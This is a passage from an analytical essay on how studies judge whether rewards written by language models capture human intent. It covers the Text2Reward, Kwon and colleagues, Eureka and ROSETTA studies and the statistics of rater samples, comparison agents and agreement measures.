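The 36% figure compares two groups, so it cannot be applied to Text2Reward's movement tasks, which had no comparison condition. Hróbjartsson and colleagues also found that, in the treated groups, unblinded assessors recorded 35% fewer failures than blinded ones, which is easier to apply. Text2Reward reports 14 failures in 600 rollouts. If its authors undercounted to the same degree, the true number would be about 22, and the overall success rate would fall from 97.7% to 96.4%.

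The authors may have been more or less lenient with robots than doctors are with patients, but the calculation suggests that misjudging individual videos is a minor problem here. The choice of criterion matters far more, because a single decision about which side of the ant should face up could turn nearly all 98 successes into failures. Blinding would not help with that, since an outsider who knew only the words "lie down" and nothing about the agent's training might well accept an ant on its back too.

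### Which tasks the authors could judge

Xie and colleagues had good reasons to judge the agents by eye. They state that no expert-written rewards existed for these tasks, and earlier studies had also relied on people watching videos. People can also notice faults that some formulas miss, such as the unnatural walking that scored highly on HumanoidBench. The videos are public, and the paper includes the reward code for four of the six tasks. Xie and colleagues also disclosed the lie-down problem. They conclude only that the method can produce new movements, and a few sound cases are enough to support that.

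This defence works best for the two flips, because someone who had not seen the instruction could probably name the movement from the video. The main doubt is whether a flip with a bad landing should count, and readers can watch the landings and decide.

Moving forward is also easy to recognise, but here the authors could have compared GPT-4's reward with an existing one. They note that Gym MuJoCo, the collection that contains both robots, provides each one with a written reward for a simple task. For Hopper and Ant, that task is moving forward. Training an agent on the existing reward would have shown whether GPT-4's version did any better.

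For the waving task, a viewer can check which leg moves and whether the body stays in place, but deciding what counts as a wave is harder. The code rewards the speed of the leg's joints in either direction, so a rapid tremble could score as well as a broad sweep. The authors do not say whether they would have accepted a tremble as a wave.

The defence does not cover the lying-down task, because readers can see in the public videos which side of the ant faces up, but not which side the authors had in mind when they wrote the instruction, or whether they had thought about it.

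## Users rating agents trained for their own goal

If a user chooses the goal, conveys it to the language model and judges the result herself, the evaluation does not depend on the authors' intentions. Kwon and colleagues tried this with ten users in a pilot study after their automated negotiation tests.

### The pilot study

Each user first chose how she wanted Alice to bargain with Bob over the books, hats and balls. She could pick one of the four styles from the automated tests (versatile, push-over, competitive or stubborn) or name her own. She didn't know how the researchers had defined the four styles.

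She then read ten negotiations by an agent that had learned to collect points, with no particular style. She chose one where Alice showed the style she wanted, one where Alice didn't, and a third of either kind. She marked each "yes" or "no" and added a short explanation.

The researchers put these three examples into GPT-3's prompt and trained an agent on GPT-3's answers. They trained a second agent the same way, but with the user's "yes" and "no" labels swapped. Both agents then took part in ten test negotiations. For each negotiation, the user rated how well each agent matched her style, from 1 (least aligned) to 5 (most aligned).

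The agents trained on the users' own labels received an average rating of 3.72, compared with 1.56 for those trained on the flipped labels. Kwon and colleagues report p < 0.001 for the difference, meaning a gap this large would be very unlikely if the labels had no effect on the ratings.

In this study, unlike in the automated tests, users supplied both the intent and the specification. Nobody had to write a formula for "considerate" or "ambitious". Users could also judge agents by conditions they had never stated, such as that a stubborn agent must still reach a deal.

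The ratings also came after training, so the agents could not exploit them. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) includes this separation in its definition of the reward design problem, where the fitness function is available only for evaluation.

Still, the users had limited ways to express a style. Their examples came from an agent whose only goal was points, so someone who wanted a considerate negotiator may have found no good example among the ten. Alice and Bob also negotiate through five moves instead of sentences: propose, insist, agree, disagree and end. A user who asked for a polite agent had to judge its politeness from the offers it made and how often it insisted on them.

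### Is the difference real?

Kwon and colleagues don't name the statistical test behind their p-value or say whether its unit of analysis was the user or the individual rating. The choice matters because ten ratings from one user are not independent tests of the method, since they all depend on the same set of examples, the same trained agent and how that user applies the rating scale.

If n users give k ratings each, and any two ratings by the same user have correlation ρ, the ratings carry about as much information on the average as this number of independent ratings:

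n × k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

If ten users each give ten ratings, and ratings from the same user have a correlation of 0.5, the 100 ratings of an agent carry about as much information as 18 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.8, the equivalent number is about 12. Kwon and colleagues don't report the correlation, so these values are illustrative. Longer sessions, like extra rollouts of a single policy, would hardly help. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand negotiations per user would raise the equivalent number only to about 20.

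A cautious analysis counts each user once, using a sign test. If the labels made no difference, each user would be equally likely to favour either agent, and the chance that all ten would favour the same one is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.002. The p-value rises to about 0.02 if nine of the ten favour the right agent and 0.11 if eight do. Kwon and colleagues don't report how many users favoured the right agent. The averages imply only that at least six did, since no user's gap can exceed four points.

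A two-sided sign test on ten users can't give a p-value below 0.002, so Kwon and colleagues must have used a different test. That doesn't mean they treated the ratings as independent. A paired t-test on the users' averages also takes the size of each gap into account. It would give roughly 0.0003 if the reported spreads (±1.2 and ±1.05) are standard deviations of single ratings, ratings by the same user correlate at 0.5, and each user's scores for the two agents are unrelated. Under less favourable assumptions, the p-value would be nearer 0.002. The gap is therefore probably real, and the comparison is the weaker point of the study.

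Blair, Larson and Law (2025) avoided the ambiguity in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, a later study of the same kind of reward. They calculated each method's accuracy for each participant and compared the paired figures with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the direction and relative size of each participant's difference.

### What an opposite agent can show

The difference between the two agents has two parts:

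own − opposite = (own − neutral) + (neutral − opposite)

Here "neutral" is the rating the user would give an agent with no particular style. Only the first part measures how much her examples helped. If the neutral agent would have scored 3.5, her examples added 0.22 points, and the other 1.94 came from training the second agent to do what she disliked. If it would have scored 2, the pilot's result would be the same, but her examples would have added 1.72 points.

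Kwon and colleagues already had a suitable neutral agent, the one whose negotiations supplied the examples. If the users had rated it on the same ten test negotiations, the study could have separated the two parts without further training.

The flipped labels may also have failed to produce an agent with the opposite style. Kwon and colleagues describe flipping the labels but don't mention rewriting the explanations. If the explanations stayed the same, GPT-3's prompt may have paired "no" with a reason why Alice was being polite. Such contradictory examples could make the rewards erratic, and a user might give an erratic agent a 1 whatever style she had asked for.

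The average of 3.72 is hard to interpret without a comparison, since the researchers set no threshold for success. It is above the middle of the scale, but many individual ratings were at or below it. If users gave whole numbers and ±1.2 is the standard deviation of the 100 ratings, at least 15 ratings must have been 3 or lower. If only 15 were that low, nearly all of them must have been 1s. The agent therefore either missed the style badly in some negotiations or was middling in more of them.

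Comparison with the opposite agent may also have raised the 3.72, because an agent that sometimes gives way looks considerate beside one that refuses every compromise. Kwon and colleagues don't mention hiding which agent was which. Hiding this would probably have made little difference, because a user who had asked for a push-over could recognise its opposite from a few moves.

### Could toughness alone explain the gap?

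Four of the ten users chose soft styles such as polite, push-over, considerate and compromising. Four chose hard styles such as stubborn, competitive and ambitious, and two chose versatile.

In the automated tests, the average point difference between the agent and Bob separated these styles fairly well. Competitive agents finished 2.92 points ahead of Bob and stubborn ones 1.36 ahead, while push-overs finished 2.95 behind. Versatile agents finished about level, at 0.17 ahead.

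Suppose GPT-3 had learned from a user's examples only whether she wanted Alice to concede or hold out. A user who asked for "considerate" would get an agent that conceded a lot, while the opposite agent would concede little. She would prefer the first, even if she had hoped for an agent that worked out which items Bob valued and traded accordingly. A user who asked for "ambitious" would prefer an agent that held out to one that conceded, even if she wanted a good deal and the agent was merely stubborn.

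This could account for the whole result. If the two users who chose "versatile" saw no difference between their agents, an average gap of 2.7 points among the other eight would produce the overall gap of 2.16. A gap that large is plausible between a pushover and a hard bargainer on a scale from 1 to 5.

That explanation is an inference from the styles the users chose. Kwon and colleagues did not test it or report ratings by style. GPT-3 may well have picked up finer distinctions, because the explanations gave it more information than the labels did, but an opposite-style comparison would give much the same result whether or not it did.

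### A ladder of comparisons

The comparison agents below run roughly from easiest to hardest to beat. In each case, the user rates her own agent and the comparison agent without knowing which is which.

| Comparison agent | What a win for the user's own agent would show | What would remain in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite intent | Her labels changed the behaviour in a direction she noticed. | Her agent may only be on the right side of a broad divide. |
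| No intent: the same method without her examples | Her examples improved on what the method does by itself. | The method may produce a poor negotiator when it has no goal. |
| Generic well-behaved agent | Her examples gave her something that a sensible default lacks. | Any agent with a broadly similar style might have pleased her as much. |
| Agent of another user with a similar style | The reward reflects her own version of the style. | Both agents may break a condition she would insist on. |
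| Agent trained on a reward that she or an expert wrote | The language model can replace that person's work. | The written reward may be a bad one. |
| Agent trained directly on her labels | The language model adds something to what her labels contain. | With few labels, this agent is easy to beat. |

The second comparison can be too easy. In the matrix games, when GPT-3 was given no goal, its labels were about as accurate as random guesses, and it often invented the payoffs. An agent trained on such labels is a poor example of what a user would get if she had expressed no wish, and the agent that simply collected points would have been a better example.

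Comparing a user's agent with another user's raises a different problem, because the result depends on who the other user is. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) measures the benefit of a personal reward model by comparing its accuracy with that of a model fitted to another user chosen at random. In the pilot, a random choice would often have repeated the opposite-style comparison, because for each of the eight users with a soft or hard style, four of the nine other users wanted the opposite extreme.

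Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, measured how much this choice can matter, although they studied text classification, not reinforcement learning. Their language model sorted news articles into 15 categories using six earlier items from a user's history. They then swapped in other histories and recorded the loss in accuracy.

| What replaced the user's own history | Loss in accuracy (percentage points) |
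|---|---|
| A random user's history | 10.1 |
| A similar user's history | 3.6 |
| Items from several other users, matched on category and similar in text | 0.9 |
| Nothing, with a model trained without histories | 2.3 |

With a random user's history, the model was 7.9 points less accurate than a model trained without any history. This drop accounts for most of the 10.1-point gap. The gap also depended little on the individual user, since the category labels of the earlier articles, without their text, reproduced 86% of it. Topic may have played the same role here as toughness did in the pilot.

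For users whose data had not been in training, the advantage of their own history over a similar user's fell to 0.65 points, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to 2.2. The interval includes zero, but that doesn't prove the personal history was useless. The same users still showed a gap of 7.9 points against a random user's history, so someone who had run only that comparison would have reported a large personal benefit.

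The pilot could have included the similar-user comparison with little extra work, since the researchers had already trained an agent for each user. The user who chose "considerate" could have rated the agents trained for the other soft styles alongside her own. Asking her to pick out her own agent would have made this an identification test.

An expert's reward is in principle a stronger baseline, although Booth and colleagues' results suggest that it may be easy to beat. In a fair comparison for a negotiating style, a programmer would question the user, write a reward and revise it after watching the trained agent. If GPT-3's reward did as well as the programmer's after three examples, that would be strong evidence that it is useful in practice.

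Kwon and colleagues have a reasonable reply to much of this. They call the study a pilot and say they plan a larger one. They hypothesized only that users would perceive a significant difference between the two agents, and an opposite-style agent is a sensible way to test that. Before running harder comparisons, researchers need to know whether a user's three examples affect the agent at all. The pilot shows that the examples probably do. But its conclusion goes further and calls the agents aligned with the users' objectives. To support that claim, the researchers would need to compare each user's agent with at least a neutral agent, and preferably with one trained for a similar user.

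### The closest follow-up

Neither the promised larger study nor a replication of the pilot appears to have been published. The description of Kwon and colleagues' public code lists prompts and training code but no user ratings, so outsiders can't easily reanalyse the result by user or style.

The study closest to a follow-up is by Blair and colleagues, who used a modified version of Kwon and colleagues' method as a baseline. They tested whether the language model's judgments agreed with those of the person whose values it was supposed to apply, but they didn't train any agents.

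In the first experiment, 21 participants judged whether an agent behaved respectfully as it gathered apples on a small grid divided into four orchards, each belonging to a different agent. Participants gave feedback on a few examples and then labelled 50 scenarios, 20 of which the researchers set aside to test the rewards. In the second experiment, nine participants decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident.

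The baseline received examples that a participant had explained, four in the first experiment and six in the second. The researchers' system added a dialogue in which the language model guessed what the participant cared about and suggested other considerations. The researchers also trained small neural networks on 30 labels per participant, either a separate network for each person or one shared by everybody.

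| Reward | Respect, balanced accuracy | Car dilemmas, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline based on Kwon and colleagues' method | 59% | 53% |
| Language model with reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Network trained on the participant's own labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing scores 50%. The baseline was not far above that. In Kwon and colleagues' automated negotiation tests, GPT-3's labels had been 90% accurate. The tasks, models and measures differ, so the drop can't be attributed to any one cause. It probably arose partly because the earlier tests used simple rules, while real participants applied complicated ones. Blair and colleagues identified 12 features that participants used to judge respect, and only one pair of participants used the same set.

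The results also show why a study needs more than one kind of comparison. In the car dilemmas, the network trained on everyone's labels did almost as well as the personal ones, so a reward could score well there by reflecting what most participants thought, even if it captured little of any one person's view. For respect, the shared network did no better than guessing, so accuracy above 50% there is better evidence that a reward has captured an individual's values.

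Training directly on the participant's labels beat both language-model rewards in the car dilemmas. For respect, it only tied with the baseline, despite using 30 labels to the baseline's four. A language model seems most useful when people disagree and labels are scarce, and Blair and colleagues interpret their results the same way.

These figures don't refute the pilot. Blair and colleagues used GPT-3.5, a model several generations old, and an agent can do better than the labels it was trained on, as happened in the matrix games. The difference between the two language-model rewards in the car dilemmas is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 4 to 27 points.

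The participants' standards also changed during the experiment. Some began with simple ideas of respect, such as staying in one's own orchard, and revised them after seeing new examples or the language model's suggestions. Participants labelled the test scenarios only after this dialogue, so part of the reflective system's advantage may come from participants moving towards the considerations it had raised, rather than from the system learning what they already wanted. It would help to separate these two effects if participants also labelled some scenarios before the dialogue.

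## Outside raters choosing between videos

A user who rates an agent trained for her own goal knows what she wanted, but she may also hope to see the agent do it. Outside raters are less likely to hope for this. Ma and colleagues asked a group of outside raters to judge whether a person's written comments had improved one of Eureka's rewards.

### Four comments and a vote

In this experiment, a simulated humanoid had to learn to run. GPT-4 wrote one reward per round instead of 16, and a person's comment replaced the automatic summary of training.

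The first agent moved in a kind of forward squat jump, so the commenter asked for running instead. The second alternated its legs but kept its torso very low, which the commenter compared to a duck walk. The third hopped on one foot, and the commenter asked again for upright running. In the fourth comment, the commenter asked GPT-4 to restore a penalty for a low torso that it had dropped from the code. GPT-4 then wrote the fifth and last reward.

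Ma and colleagues showed two videos in random order to 20 students not involved in the research and asked which they preferred. One showed the agent trained with the comments, and the other showed an agent trained on the best reward from Eureka's automatic search.

| Agent | Forward velocity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward revised through comments | 5.58 | 15 |
| Best reward from the automatic search | 7.53 | 5 |

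If each student had been equally likely to pick either video, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be

p = 2 × [C(20,15) + C(20,16) + … + C(20,20)] / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.04

where C(20,k) is the number of ways to choose k students out of 20. The 95% interval for the share of similar students who would prefer the revised agent runs from about 53% to 89%, by Wilson's method. A majority is therefore likely, but it could be a narrow one. With one vote fewer for the revised agent, p would have been 0.12.

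The design avoids some problems that arise when authors judge their own agents. The students had not chosen the goal, and because the order was random, a habit of picking the first video would not favour either agent. Ma and colleagues also published all the comments and rewards, so readers can check what the commenter asked for.

### Preference and intent

Students who vote for the video they prefer are judging the reward by their own taste. The experiment involved two other standards. The revised agent is 26% slower, so it does worse by the original instruction to GPT-4, which was to make the humanoid run as fast as possible. It probably does better by the standard of the commenter, who wanted upright running without squat jumps or hopping.

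The students' preferences probably matched the commenter's intent, since most people asked to imagine running would picture an upright body and two working legs. But this match depends on the goal being ordinary. If an animator wanted a humanoid that waddles like a duck and the language model wrote a reward for normal running, students asked only which video they prefer might well choose the normal run. The study would then count the reward as a success even though it did not match her intent. If the language model had written a reward that produced an excellent waddle, the students might have voted against it.

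The commenter was best placed to judge the final agent, but the published exchange ends with the fifth reward and includes no verdict on the agent it produced. Ma and colleagues write that "we have used feedback that is as colloquial as possible", which suggests that they wrote the comments themselves. If so, the closest thing to the commenter's verdict is their remark that the agent acquired a safer and more stable gait, "as instructed by the human". None of the four comments mentions safety or stability, although they may have had both in mind from the start, and an upright robot may well be more stable.

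The colloquial wording was meant to show that giving feedback requires no expertise. The first three comments support this, since anyone could say that a robot is hopping on one foot. The fourth doesn't, because only someone who had compared two versions of the reward code would know that a penalty had disappeared.

A choice between two videos also can't show whether either agent runs well enough. If both run badly, one will still get more votes. Ma and colleagues don't mention an option to reject both, so the 15 votes could come from students who thought the revised agent ran well or just slightly less badly than the other. A second question, such as whether each robot's running was acceptable, would have distinguished these possibilities with little extra effort.

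### The slower agent won

The study's most useful result is that the students' preferences didn't match the benchmark scores. The task's fitness function F measures forward progress, so the revised agent scores lower on it. If Eureka's automatic search had trained both agents, it would have kept the reward for the agent that only five of the 20 students preferred.

The voters ranked the two agents in the opposite order from F, a mismatch that Ma and colleagues had conceded was possible. In a later version of the paper, they describe the revised agent as running "a bit slower", which makes the disagreement sound smaller than it is.

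A single example can't show how common such disagreements are. They are especially likely in running, because the formula counts only distance covered, while viewers also notice how the robot moves. They should be rarer in a task like balancing a pole.

The same disagreement makes the vote a weak test of the comments. The automatic search had selected its reward from as many as 400 candidates based on speed, and it had no instruction about gait. The students were in effect comparing an agent built to run fast with one built to run naturally. Their votes suggest that this difference in goals mattered to them, but don't show whether four rounds of comments are a good way to convey the goal of running naturally.

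Two other comparison agents would have tested that better. For the first, the researchers could have told GPT-4 the commenter's wishes at the outset, such as "run upright, using both legs in turn", and had it write rewards without further help. If the students had still preferred the agent trained with comments, the gain would have come from the rounds of correction. The second is the squat-jumping agent from the first round, which the researchers had already trained. It would have been easier to beat, but it came from the same procedure and had the same instruction, so they could have credited a win to the comments with more confidence.

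Ma and colleagues' revised agent won with far less searching, since GPT-4 wrote only five rewards for it, so having more chances to succeed can't explain its win. But the other agent's longer search was for speed, and it may have found faster and stranger ways of running, which would have helped the slower agent win a vote about gait.

### Why more raters cannot replace more tasks

Ma and colleagues present human feedback as a general capability of Eureka, but they tested it on only one task, by asking 20 students to choose between two videos. Asking 2,000 students would have measured their preference more precisely, but it would still not have shown whether feedback also helps a robot climb stairs or carry a tray.

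Psychologists face the same problem when they show people a selection of words or faces. They want conclusions about people and about words or faces in general, but for a long time many of them treated only the people as a sample. Herbert Clark criticised this practice in language research in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973). Judd, Westfall and Kenny set out a model that accounts for uncertainty from both samples in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (2017).

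Applied to robot videos, their model can be written in terms of d_tr, the amount by which rater r scores the agent with the language-model reward above the comparison agent on task t:

d_tr = δ + a_t + b_r + e_tr

Here δ is the average advantage over all the tasks and raters of interest. The term a_t is the extra advantage on task t, b_r is rater r's general leaning towards one kind of agent, and e_tr is everything else that affects that rater's judgement of that task. If R raters each judge all T tasks, the average of their scores has the variance

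σ_T² / T + σ_R² / R + σ_E² / (T × R)

where σ_T², σ_R² and σ_E² are the variances of the three terms. The task variance σ_T² measures how much the agent's advantage changes from one task to another. It doesn't measure how much the tasks differ in difficulty, because both agents attempt the same task and any difficulty they share cancels out.

Adding raters reduces the second and third terms of the formula but not the first. Suppose the variances are 0.64 for tasks, 0.25 for raters and 1.0 for the rest. With one task and 20 raters, the standard error is √(0.64 + 0.0125 + 0.05), or about 0.84. The table compares this with other designs.

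| Tasks | Raters | Who judges what | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Everyone judges the one task | 0.84 |
| 1 | 2,000 | Everyone judges the one task | 0.80 |
| 20 | 20 | Everyone judges every task | 0.22 |
| 20 | 20 | Each rater judges a different task | 0.31 |

The last design uses only 20 judgements, as many as Ma and colleagues collected. Judd and colleagues treat each rater-item pair in such a design as a single unit, so the variance is (0.64 + 0.25 + 1.0) / 20. Spreading the students over 20 tasks would cut the standard error by almost two thirds without taking any more of their time. However, it would require training 20 pairs of agents instead of one, which is probably why researchers find it easier to add raters.

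These variances are invented for illustration, and we can't estimate real ones from Eureka's vote. It covered only one task, so it can't show how much the advantage varies between tasks, and the p-value of 0.04 doesn't account for that uncertainty. According to the psychologist Katie Wolsiefer, the results of such an analysis extend to new participants only if they see exactly the same stimuli. For Eureka, this means new students watching the same two videos.

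Treating the p-value as evidence about the method could therefore be badly misleading. Suppose the language-model reward has no average advantage (δ = 0) and the variances are those above. A researcher who tests one task with 20 raters and ignores task variance will calculate a standard error of √(1.25 / 20), or 0.25, and call any average beyond ±0.49 significant. The true standard error is 0.84, so the researcher will get a falsely significant result about 56% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

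With 2,000 raters, the researcher will mistake a real difference on one task for evidence that the method is better in general about 95% of the time. Extra raters make this mistake more likely because one of the two agents really is somewhat better on almost any single task, and a large enough sample will detect the difference.

Errors this large also occur outside the invented example. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments with linguistic materials and found that, in extreme cases, two standard tests produced false positives at least ten times as often as intended. In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), Judd, Westfall and Kenny also found substantial bias in analyses that ignore either of the two samples.

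Adding tasks helps only if they represent the tasks that the claim is about, which hand-picked ones may not.

### One trained agent per reward

Two videos are not enough to support even the narrower claim that the revised reward is better for running. Each video shows one trained policy, and training again with the same reward can produce a different gait because training involves chance. The students could have been responding to a lucky training run rather than a better reward.

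Suppose the two rewards are equally good, and each leads to a natural gait in half of training runs. If the researchers train one agent on each, there is a one-in-four chance that only the revised agent will run naturally. The students would then prefer that agent, possibly by a wide margin, and recruiting more students would only confirm the preference.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that scoring a reward from a single training run is "more noisy", but they don't say how they chose the policies for the videos. If they had trained agents on each reward five times, as in their benchmark experiments, and shown each student a randomly chosen pair of videos, the results would have depended less on chance in any one training run.

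Two terms in the final reward code give reason for concern. GPT-4 included a penalty for having both feet off the ground, which counts how many of two sensor readings are exactly zero. According to the published code for the humanoid's observations, those readings are forces at joints, which don't show whether the feet are touching the ground. The reward also includes a bonus for alternating leg movements, calculated as the absolute difference between two joint angles. A robot can get that bonus by holding still in a pose where the angles differ.

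The reward already included the same bonus in the second and third rounds. The agent alternated its legs in the second round and hopped on one foot in the third, so the bonus alone didn't determine the gait. Other changes to the reward between those rounds may explain the difference, but chance in training could have contributed too. If the final agent did run on both legs, the two terms meant to produce that gait may have had little to do with it. Another training run on the final reward could therefore have ended in hopping again.

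### Who the raters are

The 20 raters were graduate and undergraduate students whose familiarity with reinforcement learning varied widely. Some may have recognised what they were seeing, because a student who has trained simulated robots knows that agents rewarded for speed often move strangely. She might guess which video the researchers hoped she would choose, even if nobody had told her how the agents were trained.

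This concern is stronger with colleagues from the researchers' own lab, who may have heard about the project or seen earlier videos. Loyalty is less of a problem in this study because both agents came from Eureka, so either result would have reflected well on some version of it. In a comparison between a new method and a competitor's, colleagues who recognised their own group's agent would have a reason to favour it.

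Crowdworkers, whom researchers recruit online and usually pay per task, rarely know anything about the research group, and they can provide a larger and more varied sample. But they may rush, so researchers need to check that they are paying attention, for instance by including a pair of videos in which one robot clearly falls over. People without technical training may also miss problems that an engineer would notice, such as a gait that would soon wear out a real robot's knees.

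Who should rate the videos depends on the claim. If the claim is that people will be comfortable near a running robot, the raters should be people who would share a space with it, such as warehouse staff or hospital visitors. If the claim is that the agent follows a written brief, any attentive person who has read it can check the stated conditions, and crowdworkers may do this just as well as students. But if the claim is that the reward captured what one person wanted, including what she left unsaid, even a large, diverse pool of strangers can't settle it.

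Ma and colleagues don't report whether students who knew reinforcement learning voted differently from those who didn't. If experienced students cast most of the votes for the slower agent, the result would be weaker evidence of what ordinary viewers prefer. With 20 students, though, a breakdown could have revealed only a very large difference.

### What agreement between raters shows

Researchers often report agreement between raters as a sign that their judgements can be trusted. In Eureka's vote, two students picked at random would have chosen the same video 61% of the time, which is only moderately above the 47% that an even split of ten votes each would have given.

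The usual measures of agreement correct for chance. One of the most common, Fleiss' kappa, is

κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

where P is the proportion of pairs of raters who agree and P_e is the proportion expected if they voted at random with the same overall split. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Kappa measures whether raters distinguish between items in the same way, so it is uninformative when they judge only one pair of videos. With one pair, the formula gives −1/(R − 1) for R raters, however they split, and is undefined if they are unanimous. For 20 students, it gives about −0.05 whether they split 15 to 5 or 19 to 1. Measuring agreement would require more pairs, and more tasks would be needed to measure the method's advantage.

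If raters judged many pairs and kappa was high, this would show that they were responding to something they all noticed, but not that it was what the intent-holder cared about. All 20 students could agree that the upright run looks better than the animator's duck walk while applying the same wrong standard.

Disagreement is equally ambiguous when raters are asked for their preference. The five students who chose the faster agent may have valued speed, which would not be a mistake. If the researchers had instead asked which agent better followed the instruction to run upright on both legs, the same five votes would more likely have resulted from carelessness, an unclear video or an unclear instruction.

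Measuring how often outsiders agree with the intent-holder would be more informative. She could judge a set of video pairs without knowing which reward had produced which agent, and the outsiders could judge the same pairs after reading her instructions. If their choices usually matched hers across many tasks, researchers would have some justification for letting outsiders judge further agents in her place. Where the choices differed, her reasons might reveal a condition she had never stated.

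## Users reporting satisfaction over repeated requests

People who want a robot to do something rarely stop at one request. They watch the result and ask for changes to what they dislike. Srivastava, Wang and colleagues based their evaluation in *ROSETTA* (2026) on such exchanges. As in Kwon and colleagues' pilot, the people who made the requests also judged the results, but in *ROSETTA* they made many more requests and used their own words.

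### 116 requests from five people

The robot was a simulated arm in five settings. In two, the policy controlled the arm's movements directly to push a ball to a target or put it in a bin. In the other three, it combined ready-made skills (pick, place and push) to handle cubes, fruit, balls and a drawer.

The researchers hired five annotators through Upwork, a freelancing marketplace. An annotator watched a video a few seconds long and asked for a change. ROSETTA then wrote new rewards and trained new policies, and the annotator rated the result before making the next request. The same annotator handled a whole sequence of requests, and a sequence of four took two to four days. The first two settings together had 20 sequences of four requests, and the others had 15 sequences of two or three, for a total of 35 sequences and 116 requests.

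ROSETTA processes a request in three steps. GPT-4o rewrites it as an explicit instruction, using images of the robot's last run and the earlier requests. One annotator asked whether the ball could start further back, and then said "no, get it to the center". GPT-4o had to interpret "no" as rejecting the robot's performance, not the goal, and keep the earlier request about the ball's starting position. GPT-4o then plans the reward in stages, and o1-mini, another OpenAI model, writes the code.

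Unlike in the earlier studies, the users chose the goals, so the researchers could not pick only those that suited their method. The 116 requests also cover a much wider range than Text2Reward's six movements or the single running task in Eureka's vote.

However, the five annotators made about 23 requests each. If any two answers from the same annotator had a correlation of just 0.1, the 116 answers would carry about as much information as 36 independent ones. The 95% interval around 86% satisfaction would run from about 71% to 94%, instead of 79% to 91%.

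### Why three measures are better than one

Srivastava and colleagues measured satisfaction, the match between request and code, and the success of the trained policy.

| Measure | Who or what decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | The annotator compares the new video with the previous one. | More satisfied after 86% of requests |
| Match | Robotics experts read the request, the plan and the code. | 78% |
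| Success | A test written by o1-mini checks each run. | 87% on average |

The success rate alone is weak evidence that the reward captures intent, because the language model writes both the reward and the success test. If it writes them for the wrong task, the robot can pass the test without doing what the user asked.

Srivastava and colleagues tested ROSETTA without the step in which GPT-4o interprets the request. For requests that depended on context, the share that left the annotator more satisfied fell from 84.6% to 70%. Yet success rates stayed high because, according to the ROSETTA project page, the later steps often left the reward unchanged when a request was unclear, and the robot could already learn that reward. Judged by success rates alone, the interpretation step would have seemed unnecessary.

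A policy can also satisfy the user while failing the test. One annotator wanted the robot to push a ball along the table to a place next to the bin. She chose a policy that pushed the ball gently and ineffectually and had a success rate of zero. The policies with high success rates picked the ball up and put it down in the right place. Srivastava and colleagues explain that the push mattered more to her than the position, though her wording hadn't made that clear.

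The experts' ratings help locate such faults. An expert who finds that the code matches the request can look for the problem in training, while a mismatch suggests that the language model is at fault. But the experts could judge the annotator's intent only from her words, so they couldn't have known that she cared more about the push.

The success and satisfaction figures also sometimes describe different policies. For each request, the researchers reported the success rate of the most successful policy, while annotators rated the policy they liked best. These were the same policy only 66% of the time. For about 90% of requests, at least one policy succeeded in more than half of its runs, but only 73% of the policies that annotators chose had a success rate of 50% or more.

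### Choosing a video before rating it

ROSETTA trained up to three versions of the reward for each request. It instructed the annotator to choose the video she thought was best and answer the satisfaction questions "for that video only". Rating only the chosen video makes a high rating more likely, even if the individual rewards are unreliable.

If each version satisfies her with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of three does is

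1 − (1 − p)³

With p = 0.5, this comes to 87.5%. The reported 86% requires a p of only about 0.48, so a language model whose rewards fail slightly more often than they succeed could still produce ROSETTA's result.

The real versions were not independent. They came from successive revisions of the same code, so a misreading of the request could spoil all three. If they always succeeded or failed together, having three to choose from would make no difference, and p would be 86%. The reliability of a single reward is therefore probably between 48% and 86%.

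Srivastava and colleagues treat the annotator's choice among videos as part of the method, which is reasonable for a product that offers its user several videos. Annotators also chose among videos when testing the other methods, so the choice does not necessarily favour ROSETTA in that comparison. But it matters for the claim that the reward captured what the user meant, because the annotator supplied some of the missing information herself when she rejected the other videos. Asking her to rate every video, or one picked at random before she saw the rest, would have separated the reward's contribution from hers.

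### More satisfied than before

To measure satisfaction, the researchers asked, "Are you more satisfied with the robot in the most recent video" than in the previous one? An annotator who answered yes then rated how much more satisfied she was from 1 to 5. If she answered no, she rated how much more dissatisfied she was. The researchers converted the answers to a score from 0 to 100:

score = 50 + 12.5 × d

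Here d is the rating minus 1, negated if the user was less satisfied. A score of 50 means no noticeable change. The average score over all requests was 79.

A new video can easily satisfy the user more than the previous one, because she had just asked for something the previous one lacked. If she asks for a ball to go in the left-hand bin and the robot drops it just short, she may well be more satisfied than when it went in the right-hand bin. Her answer would count towards the 86%, even though the robot hadn't done what she asked.

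Comparisons with the previous video also don't establish that the final video is good. Suppose a user rates four successive videos 2, 3, 1 and 2 out of 5. Two of the three changes are improvements, yet the last video is no better than the first. In ROSETTA's sequences, the share of annotators who were more satisfied was 90% after the first request, 80% after the second and third, and 89.5% after the fourth. This shows that the system kept responding to new requests, but an improvement after the fourth request could partly reflect a disappointing third video.

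The researchers asked better questions on the same form. One was "did the robot incorporate your feedback that wasn't met in the previous video?", with the options no, some and yes. Others asked whether the robot contradicted the feedback, whether it had changed in ways the annotator didn't ask for, and "How satisfied are you with the task overall, regardless of your feedback?" But the researchers calculated their satisfaction measures from the comparison with the previous video and how often annotators preferred ROSETTA's video to another method's. The share of annotators who answered "yes" when asked whether the robot incorporated their unmet feedback would be a closer measure of captured intent.

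### Requests that were ruled out

The researchers put few limits on how annotators phrased requests, but more on what they could ask for. They told annotators to avoid requests that depended on the robot's earlier actions, such as pausing above the ball and then continuing down. They also told them to accept some jitter, not to combine several goals and, in the settings with direct control, not to ask the robot to let go of an object. The form also ruled out comments on speed, though some annotators made them anyway.

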